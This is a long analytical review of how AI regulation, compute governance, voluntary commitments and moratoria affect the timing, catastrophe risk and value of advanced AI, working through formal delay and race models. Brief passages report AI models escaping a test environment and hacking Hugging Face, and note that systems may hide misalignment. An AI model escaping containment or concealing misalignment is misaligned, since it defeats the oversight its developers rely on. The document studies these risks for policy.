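# How policy actions on advanced AI change its timing, its risk and the value of the outcome: the evidence on regulation, compute governance, voluntary commitments and moratoria

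## The four instruments, the three quantities and how they combine

Advanced AI means computer systems that can do most of the intellectual work people do, including AI research. Its most capable form would be superintelligence, which Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn's *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020) describes as general AI "greatly outstripping the cognitive capacities of humans". Such systems might enormously speed up medicine, science and economic growth. They might also kill everyone or permanently escape human control. Governments and companies can try to influence the outcome through four kinds of policy action, or instruments: regulation, compute governance, voluntary commitments and moratoria. People disagree about how each instrument affects three quantities: the date when powerful systems arrive, the probability that they cause a catastrophe, and the value of the future if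 they do not.

### What each instrument acts on

Regulation acts on developers' conduct. They may continue their work only if they meet legal conditions, such as running tests, filing reports, admitting auditors or holding a licence. A current example is the FRONTIER Act, a bill from US Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. According to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026), the bill would require outside auditors to examine AI companies and allow the government to intervene against a model that threatened a catastrophe.

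Compute governance acts on the inputs that developers need to train and run AI systems, namely chips, data centres and electricity. Chips are easier to control than ideas because officials can count them and stop them at a border. The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, under rules that it has rewritten several times.

Voluntary commitments operate through promises. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Policy that names capability thresholds and ties safety measures to them. One threshold is "dramatic acceleration". As Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic meets it when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and AI is a plausible cause of the difference. Anthropic itself decides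 whether it has met the threshold. In the filing for its share offering, it told investors that it "may imminently meet" it. Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, thinks it already has.

A moratorium prohibits development outright, by law or treaty, for a fixed or open-ended period. The current example is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026. It would permanently outlaw superintelligence and freeze work on the most advanced systems until a new federal department is staffed and has safety rules in place. Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) notes that the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

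Real proposals combine the instruments. The Sanders bill would also require federal approval before any advanced model is released, which is regulation. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), it would direct the government to use export controls against superintelligence projects abroad, which is compute governance. So it makes little sense to assess the bill's effect on risk without going clause by clause.

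The word "pause" is also ambiguous. It covers any temporary stop to work on more capable systems, whether by one company, one state or several. A moratorium is a pause with legal force. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* recounts a 2023 debate among people who nearly all thought AI dangerous but disagreed about what a pause meant. Some meant a stop at the last moment before dangerous systems appear. Others meant a stop until a regulator exists, or a total stop for as long as it could be maintained. The organisers found nobody to defend the simplest version, an immediate six-month halt, although many participants had signed an open letter asking for one.

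### Timing: development and deployment

The timing effect of an instrument is the change it makes in the date at which a stated level of capability arrives. That date can be the date of development, when a system with the capability first exists, or of deployment, when people outside the company can first use it. A rule can change one date without changing the other.

A company can finish training a model months before releasing it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026 but were still unreleased in early November. Anthropic's staff were already using unreleased models to build the next ones. A rule that only required approval before release would not have restricted this training or internal use.

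Which date matters depends on the harm. Someone who wants a model's help with a weapon needs access to it, so a later release protects against that misuse unless the model is stolen. Loss of control can happen without a release. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment during testing and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Delaying only the release may even do harm, because it widens the gap between the models that exist and those that outsiders know about. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, concedes in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that policy makers already struggle to see how fast work is moving inside the laboratories.

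How much a few months of delay matter depends on the pace of AI progress, which is very fast by the usual measures. The best known is the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in the time a human expert needs, that a system is expected to complete at a given rate, most often half the time. METR (2026) had found that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that METR's November 2026 update puts the doubling time at 3.6 months and the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a work week. At that rate, six months of delay forgoes slightly more than a tripling of the horizon; at the old rate it would have forgone less than a doubling. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one score, GPT-6 Astra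 scores 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The best score rises by 14 to 16 points a year, according to the two readings in iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), so the gap between the two models is six or seven weeks of progress. But these measures rely heavily on tasks that a computer can grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Records of real work give a mixed picture. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 percent between March and October, while Naam's *The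 Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* calculates from such company data that models reach 80 percent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Six months of progress may therefore add much less research ability than the headline trend suggests, though the size of the difference is unknown.

There is also a more basic reason to state timing effects in dates rather than points of capability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI ability has equal steps the way the Celsius scale does. A month is always about the same length of time, though someone still has to choose the test that decides when AI has reached the "stated level".

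### Catastrophe probability and conditional value

Catastrophe probability is the chance that advanced AI causes human extinction, or an irreversible loss of human control, over a stated period. Estimates need to specify both the event and the period, because without them people can seem to contradict each other when they may not. In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were "low". Within weeks, Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw "a reasonable chance" of a world where disaster comes in six months, as quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The METR review assessed particular existing models, while Christiano was talking about the near future and about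 an event (very many deaths, or the overthrow of the government) that could fall well short of extinction. Neither gave a number. Mother Jones adds that most people who fear such outcomes expect them to be years away, not months.

Delay lowers this probability only through what people do with the extra time, so Bostrom and colleagues propose judging a path of AI development by how much safety work, weighted for quality, gets done along it. Delay can also raise the probability. Chips and ideas may accumulate while development is paused, so that capability jumps when it resumes (an "overhang"), or the delay may constrain only the more careful competitors.

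Conditional value is the expected value of the future given that no existential catastrophe occurs. A world can survive AI and still turn out badly, under a permanent dictatorship for instance, or just worse than it could have been. Timing also affects this value. Bostrom and colleagues separate two things people may want: that humanity reaches its full potential eventually, and that it does so soon enough for people now alive to benefit. Someone who cares only about the first loses little by waiting a long time. People weigh the two differently, and measurement can't settle who is right. But this may be less of an obstacle to agreement than it seems. David Manheim, who argued for a pause in the 2023 debate, came away convinced that most of the disagreement there was about predictions rather than values.

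### The identity

The quantities combine as a product:

$$\text{expected value} = (1-b)\times(1-p)\times V$$

Here *b* is the background risk, the chance that something other than AI, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, ruins humanity's prospects before AI arrives. The other two terms are catastrophe probability, *p*, and conditional value, *V*. The formula gives a catastrophe a value of zero, and *V* accounts for any background risk that remains after AI arrives. The arrival date has no factor of its own because it affects the result through *b*, *p* and *V*. A later date raises *b* and may raise or lower *p* and *V*.

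An example with invented numbers shows the sizes involved. Suppose that a rule delays advanced AI by two years, that safety work in those years cuts catastrophe probability from 20 to 18 percent, and that background risk runs at 0.1 percent a year. The chance of surviving AI goes from 0.80 to 0.82, a rise of 2.5 percent. The chance of getting through the two extra years is 0.999 × 0.999, or about 0.998, so waiting costs 0.2 percent. Together:

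$$\frac{0.82}{0.80}\times 0.998 \approx 1.023$$

The delay makes the future worth about 2.3 percent more, provided that *V* does not change. If the rule also made a surviving future about 2.2 percent worse (1 − 1/1.023), that loss would cancel the gain.

That margin is uncomfortably thin, because nobody can estimate the value of the long-run future to within two percent. An instrument that changes who ends up in control of AI could easily raise or lower *V* by more than that. An analysis that counts only lives saved from catastrophe in effect assumes that *V* does not change.

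The result also depends on the initial risk. Cutting the risk by two percentage points raises the chance of survival by a relative 2.5 percent if the risk starts at 20 percent, but by a relative 20 percent if it starts at 90 percent. So a pessimist and an optimist can agree on how much a rule changes *p* and still disagree about how much sacrifice it justifies.

Background risk can matter more than the example suggests. Astral Codex Ten guesses that AI has about a 20 percent chance of destroying the world, but that without AI there is a more than 50 percent chance that humanity will be dead or in steep decline within a hundred years. Spread evenly, 50 percent over a century is about 0.7 percent a year. Two years of waiting would then carry a 1.4 percent risk, which would offset more than half of the gain. On the blog's own view, this overstates the risk of a short delay, because the dangers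 would take generations to develop and the figure includes decline short of extinction. Background risk is a much stronger objection to a delay of decades.

### Why nobody can test this directly

None of the numbers in the example could come from an experiment. Measuring a rule's effect would require observing the same years without it, which is impossible. Catastrophe probability is also hard to estimate because the event has never happened, so there is no observed frequency to start from. Even if we could experiment on many worlds, distinguishing a probability of 18 percent from one of 20 percent at ordinary statistical standards (5 percent significance, 80 percent power) would take roughly 6,000 worlds with the delay and another 6,000 without.

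The missing comparison is a problem even for things that people can measure well. METR's researchers spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and concluded that its models were improving at about twice the earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that the use of AI explained around 80 percent of the speed-up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports these figures and METR's warning that they are very uncertain. Naam objects that much of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with the frontier, and he cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs appear to explain a large part of that gain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot settle the matter.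 While METR was working there, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down. Development continued quickly, but it might have gone even faster without his appeal, and data from inside one company cannot rule that out.

A clean safety record has the same defect. Astral Codex Ten credits the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission with the absence of a major nuclear accident since 1975, but grants that the commission achieved this by letting almost nobody build a plant. The claim also holds only if one excludes Three Mile Island, where a reactor core partly melted in 1979. Such a record does not show whether the rules made the technology safer or only limited how much of it was built.

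So other kinds of evidence have to stand in for the test, and each has its own way of going wrong.

- Formal models work out what follows from stated assumptions about risk, time and rivals. They can show that an effect is possible and which way it runs. The sizes come from whatever numbers the modeller puts in, and for catastrophe those are guesses.
- Calibrated simulations take their inputs from data, such as chip stocks and rates of progress, and produce dates. They go wrong when the trend changes, and a horizon that used to double every seven months and now doubles in under four is a large change.
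- Observation of measures in force shows what companies and states really do. But the measures are young, several of them usually start at about the same time, and the outcomes on view are release dates, audits and chip sales, which stand at some distance from extinction.
- Historical cases have the merit of being over. They are also few, and people choose them to suit. In the 2023 debate Gerald Monroe took nuclear weapons as proof that a pause cannot hold, since many countries built them; Manheim took them as proof that it can, since fewer did than would have without treaties. That second claim already contains a guess about the world without the policy.
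- Expert judgement is the only source that puts a number on catastrophe directly. Nobody can check such a forecast against a record, and the people who have thought hardest about the risk tend to be those who already feared it.
- Philosophical argument is almost the only evidence that bears on what a surviving future is worth. It can expose a bad inference or an assumption nobody had noticed, but two careful people who start from different values can follow it without a mistake and still arrive at different answers.

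## Models of how long a delay is worth its cost

The simplest formal models calculate how long a single decision-maker who controls advanced AI everywhere and has no rivals should wait before deploying it. They leave out nearly all of politics, but they specify what a delay must achieve to justify the losses it causes. Their answers range from no delay to several centuries. Most of that variation comes from different assumptions about whose losses from waiting count and how quickly waiting makes AI safer.

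### Delay and the survival of humanity

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the classic case for patience in "Astronomical Waste" (2003). He restates its result in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), that even a very long delay can be the best choice if it lowers existential risk, because the future could be so long. Suppose humanity could flourish for a billion years if it survives AI. A one-year delay then loses a billionth of the total, while cutting the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point gains about a hundredth. On those numbers, a one-point cut would make up for ten million years of waiting. Olle Häggström's *Full speed ahead!* quotes a more extreme figure from a 2013 paper by Bostrom, which values cutting existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point at 100 million lives or more.

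This is the impersonal view of delay. It counts everyone who might ever live, so lateness in itself costs next to nothing. Waiting still adds background risk. Binder (2021), whose model Bostrom describes, weighs that risk against the danger from AI. Let *h* be the background hazard, meaning the background risk per year, and let *a*(*t*) be the chance that AI launched in year *t* goes well. The chance *W* of a good outcome, and the launch date that maximises it, follow in three lines:

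$$W(t)=e^{-ht}\,a(t)$$

$$W'(t)=e^{-ht}\,\bigl[a'(t)-h\,a(t)\bigr]$$

$$W'(t)=0\;\Rightarrow\;\frac{a'(t)}{a(t)}=h$$

So the planner should keep waiting as long as another year raises the chance of success proportionally by more than the yearly chance of some other disaster. Suppose launching now carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. If the yearly chance of another disaster is 0.1 percent, the best wait is 29 years, and the risk at launch is just under 1 percent. If it is 0.7 percent, the rate implied by Astral Codex Ten's guess, the best wait falls to 11 years and the risk at launch rises to 6 percent.

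*How do AI timelines affect existential risk* offers a simpler rule, that delay tends to reduce total existential risk when the risk from AI is high compared with all the others together. I think the equation shows what this leaves out: a high risk justifies waiting only if waiting lowers it. If no amount of research made AI any safer, the planner would gain nothing by delay, even at a risk of 90 percent. (Never launching is no way out in this model, because a constant hazard eventually finishes humanity off and the centuries lived in the meantime count for nothing. That is a strange thing to assume about centuries of human life.)

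### Growth against extinction risk

According to Bostrom's summary, Jones (2024) studies a planner who decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. How long the planner should run it depends heavily on how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer (diminishing marginal utility).

The extinction risk worth accepting for growth depends on how quickly marginal utility falls as income rises, as an invented example shows. Suppose a year of life at today's income is worth 5 units of utility. If marginal utility halves whenever income doubles, a hundredfold rise in income adds 4.6 units, and a planner should accept up to a 48 percent chance of extinction to get it. If marginal utility instead falls to a quarter whenever income doubles, the same rise adds only 0.99 units. The acceptable risk is then 16.5 percent, and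 no further growth could raise it above 16.7 percent because extra income adds so little utility.

This limit does not apply to longer life, because an extra year adds a full year of value however rich people already are. In Jones's model, the tolerable risk is much higher if AI also reduces mortality.

The same logic bears on how much to spend on safety. Hall and Jones (2007) pointed out that as societies grow richer, they spend a growing share of income on health, because additional consumption matters less while extra years of life keep their value. Jones (2016) argued that this can justify restraining growth or steering innovation towards safety. Aschenbrenner (2020) used the same mechanism to argue for faster growth, which may shorten the dangerous period if humanity can already build doomsday technologies but is not yet rich enough to spend heavily on prevention. Whether the mechanism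 favours slower or faster growth therefore depends on which effect is larger.

### Delay and the people now alive

In a 2026 paper, Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. Delay would be very bad for them, because about 170,000 people die every day and he assumes that a superintelligence that went well could cut everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old. He compares launching it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

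His first model allows only two options, launching now or never. People have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, at a young adult's death rate, they would have about 1,400. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

$$(1-x)\times 1400>40\;\Rightarrow\;x<1-\frac{40}{1400}\approx 97\%$$

This figure depends almost entirely on the assumption about medicine. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the threshold would be 33 percent. People could also delay superintelligence instead of choosing between building it now and never building it.

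The second model therefore lets the planner choose a date. Here *p*₀ is the catastrophe probability today, *m*₀ is the present yearly death rate (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1400), and *r* is the continuous rate at which safety work shrinks the risk. The best waiting time is

$$t^*=\frac{1}{r}\,\ln\frac{p_0\,(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}$$

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. These are some of the results:

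| Share of risk removed each year | Risk now 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now |
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

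(Bostrom prints 14.3 years for a 95 percent risk falling by 1 percent a year, the same as in the neighbouring cell. His formula gives 31.4, so this looks like a slip.)

The longest worthwhile delays come at middling-to-slow rates of safety progress. When safety work removes 90 percent of the risk each year, little risk remains after a year or two. When it removes 1 percent, a risk of 20 percent falls to 19.8 percent in the first year. That raises the chance of success from 80 to 80.2 percent, a relative gain of a quarter of one percent, while 2.5 percent of the population dies over the same year.

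This model is nearly the same as Binder's. The main difference is that it uses a 2.5 percent yearly death rate for individuals instead of a 0.1 percent yearly hazard for the species. With the same initial risk and rate of safety progress, that change shortens the wait from 29 years to eight months. A planner who counts only existing people launches at a risk of almost 19 percent, while one who counts only humanity's survival waits until the risk is below 1 percent.

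Bostrom then adds assumptions about what people value. The next table starts from a risk of 50 percent and introduces them one at a time. A discount rate of 3 percent a year makes later years of life count for less, a quality adjustment counts life after superintelligence as twice as good, and diminishing returns make the thousandth year of a life worth less than the fiftieth.

| Share of risk removed each year | Basic model | With discounting | Plus better life | Plus diminishing returns |
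|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch now | 29.1 years | launch now | 4.4 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |

In the basic model, discounting the future makes a longer delay worthwhile, because most of the benefits of superintelligence would come centuries later, while the risk of dying comes at launch. Discounting can have the opposite effect if life after superintelligence would be far better than life now, because an impatient person wants that better life soon.

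In this table, if safety work removes half the risk each year, people with quite different attitudes to time and risk should all wait between three and four years. If it removes 1 percent a year, the answer ranges from zero to 29 years, depending on attitudes that nobody can measure precisely enough to settle the answer.

### A pause just before deployment

The models so far assume that safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks progress is more likely to come in a burst once the dangerous system exists, because researchers can then study it directly and use its abilities in their work. He assumes that safety work removes risk at 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years, at 25 percent for the next year, at 5 or 10 percent for five more years and at 2 percent from then on. The first 16 months would cut the risk roughly in half.

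If the system is five years away and risk falls by 10 percent a year until then, the best pause before deployment lasts 3.6 months when today's risk is 20 percent and 1.3 years when it is 50 percent. At a 20 percent risk, a planner who could also speed up development should build the system immediately, pause for 1.3 years and deploy it 3.7 years ahead of schedule. Bostrom's phrase for building quickly and then pausing before deployment is "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

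The pause lengths mostly follow from his assumptions. In his main set of scenarios, some pause is worthwhile in 44 cases. In 32 of them, the best pause lasts exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, which are the points at which he assumed that one stage of safety progress gives way to a slower one. The model implies that a pause should end when a burst of safety progress ends, but it can't be used to predict whether there will be a burst.

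Bostrom's model also assumes that AI can cause the catastrophe only at launch. In one variation, he doubles the ordinary death rate during the pause to allow for a more dangerous world, which shortens the best pause. But the model leaves out the risk that a system escapes before launch, which is hard to dismiss after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026. If building the system is already dangerous, the case for rushing to build it and then pausing is much weaker.

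A further version of the model replaces the fixed date with safety tests. The planner doesn't know the true risk, and a system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. In the five-year case above, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. In another case, it shortens the wait by two years and slightly raises the risk. The planner does better on balance in both cases because it can launch early if the tests go well and wait longer if they don't. This favours regulation that ties deployment to evidence over a moratorium of fixed length, though Bostrom warns that officials may struggle to write sensible criteria precisely enough.

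These models assume that a pause works as intended. Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Work could move underground, to less scrupulous developers, or into military programmes if the rules exempt national security. When the pause ends, an overhang could make progress explosive, and the world will have had less practice with weaker systems. A pause that comes too early could look pointless and leave people unwilling to pause again when it matters, and a pause might also become permanent. States may accuse one another of cheating, and a body strong enough to enforce a global halt could push the world towards totalitarianism.

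These dangers differ between kinds of pause. Bostrom is most comfortable with a leading developer spending its lead on extra precautions, because such a pause needs no enforcement and ends when a competitor catches up. He also says that any lead at present amounts to a few months (rivals who do not wait have to be modelled separately). A government moratorium can last longer but brings more risk of bureaucracy and militarisation. An international ban could close those escape routes, but it carries the greatest danger of becoming permanent. He assigns no probabilities to these considerations, so the list cannot show that a pause would do more harm than good. He also leaves them out of his calculations, so his optimal delays are not forecasts of what a real law would achieve.

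### The objections

Häggström, a mathematician who counts Bostrom among his main influences on AI, found the paper abhorrent. He objects first that it leaves out future people, whose importance Bostrom had spent years explaining. Bostrom acknowledges this and leaves the impersonal analysis, which would count them, for later. Häggström calls that a "deniability clause" and argues that a researcher is responsible for what he chooses to publish first.

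A critic of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, argued that the choice of ethics settles the answer before any modelling. The critic added that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled the species on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he does not hold the person-affecting view to be correct all things considered, but sees it as one voice in a "moral parliament" and thinks its implications are worth working out. He also noted that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might exist in the distant future. The critic accepted this, but answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if there are none.

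The critic has the stronger argument, because even a small concern for the future changes the results a lot. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's formula implies that existing people do best with a launch after eight months. If they would give up 5 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations, they could wait more than seven years, and the risk at launch would be about 9 percent instead of 19. Life expectancy changes slowly around its maximum, so a delay somewhat past that point reduces the risk with little loss.

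Bostrom's defence against the charge of recklessness is that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. The 97 percent threshold also comes from a model that he later replaces. This is a fair reading of the paper's conclusions, but the rest of the paper is less guarded. Bostrom writes there that it is "clear" that people can expect to live longer if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, where the LessWrong version has "plausible". The abstract, which may be all a minister reads, says that high catastrophe probabilities "are often worth accepting".

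Another objection concerns consent. Häggström would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence, and he notes that Bostrom doesn't mention the subject. A commenter on LessWrong similarly complained that the patient in the surgery analogy has no say. Bostrom answered that the patient presumably does get the final decision, and that one can work out an operation's consequences without settling who should decide on it. I find this reasonable, but it doesn't justify how the models measure value. They add up years of life, and people may want other things, such as a world that continues after them. Häggström expects that most people, asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would run to live to 1,000, would think the question mad. The little survey evidence in the discussion points the other way. One commenter cited work by Schubert and colleagues,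 whose participants did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the plainest terms.

Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off favours an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait. But he assumes that everyone gets the longer life. If only one person in ten got it, average life expectancy would still rise at any risk below 77 percent, and the other nine would be risking their lives without any benefit.

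### How fast waiting buys safety

Every calculation about waiting needs an estimate of how fast extra time reduces the probability of catastrophe, and nobody can measure that rate directly. Bostrom uses rates from zero to 99 percent a year to cover the range of possibilities.

The indirect evidence on safety progress is poor. Researchers can count how often AI systems fail safety tests, but the systems grow more capable every year, so a steady failure rate could hide real progress in safety methods. A falling rate could also mislead, because Häggström points to growing evidence that current systems are beginning to show the kind of situational awareness that might lead them to hide misalignment. Bostrom expects a burst of safety progress once researchers have the finished system. This is plausible, since engineers usually learn most from the real thing, but so far it rests only on argument.

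The rate at which risk falls also depends on what people do with the time. In Bostrom's basic model, with a risk of 50 percent that falls by a tenth each year, choosing the best launch date instead of launching immediately raises life expectancy from 700 years to about 909. If more money and staff raised the rate to 50 percent a year, life expectancy would reach about 1,231 years. On these assumptions, speeding up safety work adds more years than choosing the best launch date. A moratorium that kept safety researchers away from advanced models could slow the safety progress that the delay is meant to allow.

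No one has measured how fast safety work reduces the risk, but we can calculate how fast it must do so for any delay to be worthwhile. If the risk today is 20 percent, waiting is worthwhile for existing people only if safety work removes more than about 9 percent of the risk each year. For humanity's survival, the threshold is 0.4 percent a year, assuming a background hazard of 0.1 percent. If the risk is 5 percent, the two thresholds are 37 percent and 1.9 percent. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival can therefore support a delay on quite weak evidence that safety research works. Someone who counts only people now alive and thinks the risk is small would need evidence of extraordinarily fast progress, and no such evidence exists.

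## Models of races and why a rule can backfire

Waiting only delays a planner without rivals, but a developer with rivals can also fall behind them. A rule that slows one developer therefore affects who builds advanced AI first as well as how carefully they build it. An example with invented numbers shows how the change in who builds it first can outweigh the gain in care.

Suppose two labs are racing. The careful one carries a 5 percent risk of catastrophe if it arrives first, and the careless one carries 25 percent. If the race is even, total risk is 15 percent. A government then imposes a safety rule that binds only the careful lab, perhaps because the other is abroad. The rule cuts the careful lab's risk to 2 percent, but it takes so much time to comply with that the lab's chance of arriving first falls to 20 percent:

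$$0.20\times 2\%+0.80\times 25\%=20.4\%$$

The rule makes the lab it covers safer, but total risk rises by more than a third. If *q* is the careful lab's chance of arriving first under the rule, total risk is 25 − 23*q* percent, which exceeds the original 15 percent when *q* is below 10/23, or about 43 percent.

The threshold is easier to use as a proportion. Regardless of the starting odds, this rule backfires if it reduces the careful lab's chance of arriving first by more than 13 percent of its starting value (the 3 points of risk the rule removes, divided by the 23-point gap in risk between the labs under the rule). Even a rule that made the careful lab perfectly safe would backfire if it cut that chance by more than a fifth. If the careless lab's risk were 10 percent instead of 25, the original rule could cut the chance by up to 37.5 percent without backfiring. So a one-sided rule is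 most dangerous when the labs differ greatly in care.

The example assumes that the first system deployed determines the outcome. If the slower lab also deployed its system later, with its own separate risk, the rule would reduce total risk from 28.75 percent to 26.5 percent, whichever lab came first. The example also assumes that the rule does not change the careless lab's conduct. If only the first system mattered but the rule also cut the careless lab's risk to 18 percent, total risk would stay just under 15 percent despite the lost lead.

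### How much caution a lead can buy

The example takes each lab's caution as given. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman tried to explain how teams choose it in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), which introduced the model that most later work starts from. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of caution *s* between 0 and 1. Caution slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is "enmity". At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same elements to model companies, which may have low enmity because a disaster would wreck the economy they all depend on.

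When the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's caution follows from its lead, Δ. If the leader chooses caution *s*, the runner-up can win by choosing slightly less than *s* − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it stays behind, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. It stays behind when

$$(1-e)\,s\ge s-\Delta\;\Rightarrow\;s\le\frac{\Delta}{e}$$

The leader therefore chooses a level of caution equal to Δ/*e*, its lead divided by the enmity, or full caution if the lead is larger than the enmity. When *e* = 1, the risk of disaster is 50 percent with a lead of 0.5 and 70 percent with a lead of 0.3.

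Extra teams raise the risk because they narrow the average gap between the best and second-best teams, which is μ/(*n* + 1) for *n* teams. Armstrong and his co-authors found, surprisingly, that the danger also grows as teams learn about their rivals' capabilities and their own. The table gives the risk of disaster for μ = 2 and *e* = 1.

| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
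|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that doesn't know its position in the race gains little by being slightly less cautious, because that probably won't change who wins. But if the runner-up knows how far behind it is, it can work out exactly how much caution it has to give up to win.

The ordering in the table isn't universal. With two teams, μ = 1 and *e* = 0.5, the three risks are 0, 56 and 42 percent, so the race is safer when each team also knows its rival's capability than when it knows only its own. A rule that makes companies publish their capabilities could therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on how much they mind losing. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models racers that differ in strength and are unsure of one another's capabilities. It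 examines how that uncertainty affects investment in safety, according to the literature review in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026).

Market structure can have a similar effect through budgets. In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts it towards speed, which raises the risk. This result doesn't cover a new firm that brings its own money and spends it on safety, and the paper lists cautious public entry among the policies that can help.

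The model also has a critical market size. Below it, firms expect to gain from reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work), while above it they race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but it raises the risk on one side of the critical size and lowers it on the other. For compute governance, this means that a cap on chips would delay AGI in both kinds of market but reduce the risk in only one and increase it in the other.

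### A catastrophe that deters nobody

One might expect racers to hold back if the possible disaster is bad enough. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that they won't. Two players can each pay a cost *I* to deploy an AI worth *V*. It is safe with probability π, and otherwise both players lose *D*. If it is safe, the player that deployed second gets a share *S* of the value. The leader's payoff *L* and the follower's payoff *F* are

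$$L=(1-S)\pi V-(1-\pi)D-I$$

$$F=S\pi V-(1-\pi)D$$

A player deploys when *L* is greater than *F*. The disaster term is the same in both, so it cancels, and the player deploys once *V* exceeds *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π). But deploying leaves the player better off than having no AI at all only if *L* is greater than zero, which requires

$$V>\frac{I+(1-\pi)D}{(1-S)\pi}$$

Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". In it, a player deploys even though it expects a net loss from doing so. Suppose, with invented values, that the cost is 1, the chance of safety is 80 percent, the loser gets nothing and a disaster causes a loss of 100. Players deploy once the AI is worth 1.25, but they expect a net gain only if it is worth more than 26.25. If the disaster causes a loss of 1,000, the second threshold rises to 251.25 and the first stays at 1.25.

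The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that the rival is about to launch an equally safe system, so a player who holds back faces the same chance of disaster as one who deploys. The player's choice then affects only who profits. If the rival would instead spend another year on safety work, the two disaster terms would no longer cancel, and the size of the disaster would affect the player's choice. Tan contrasts this race with a nuclear standoff, where a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

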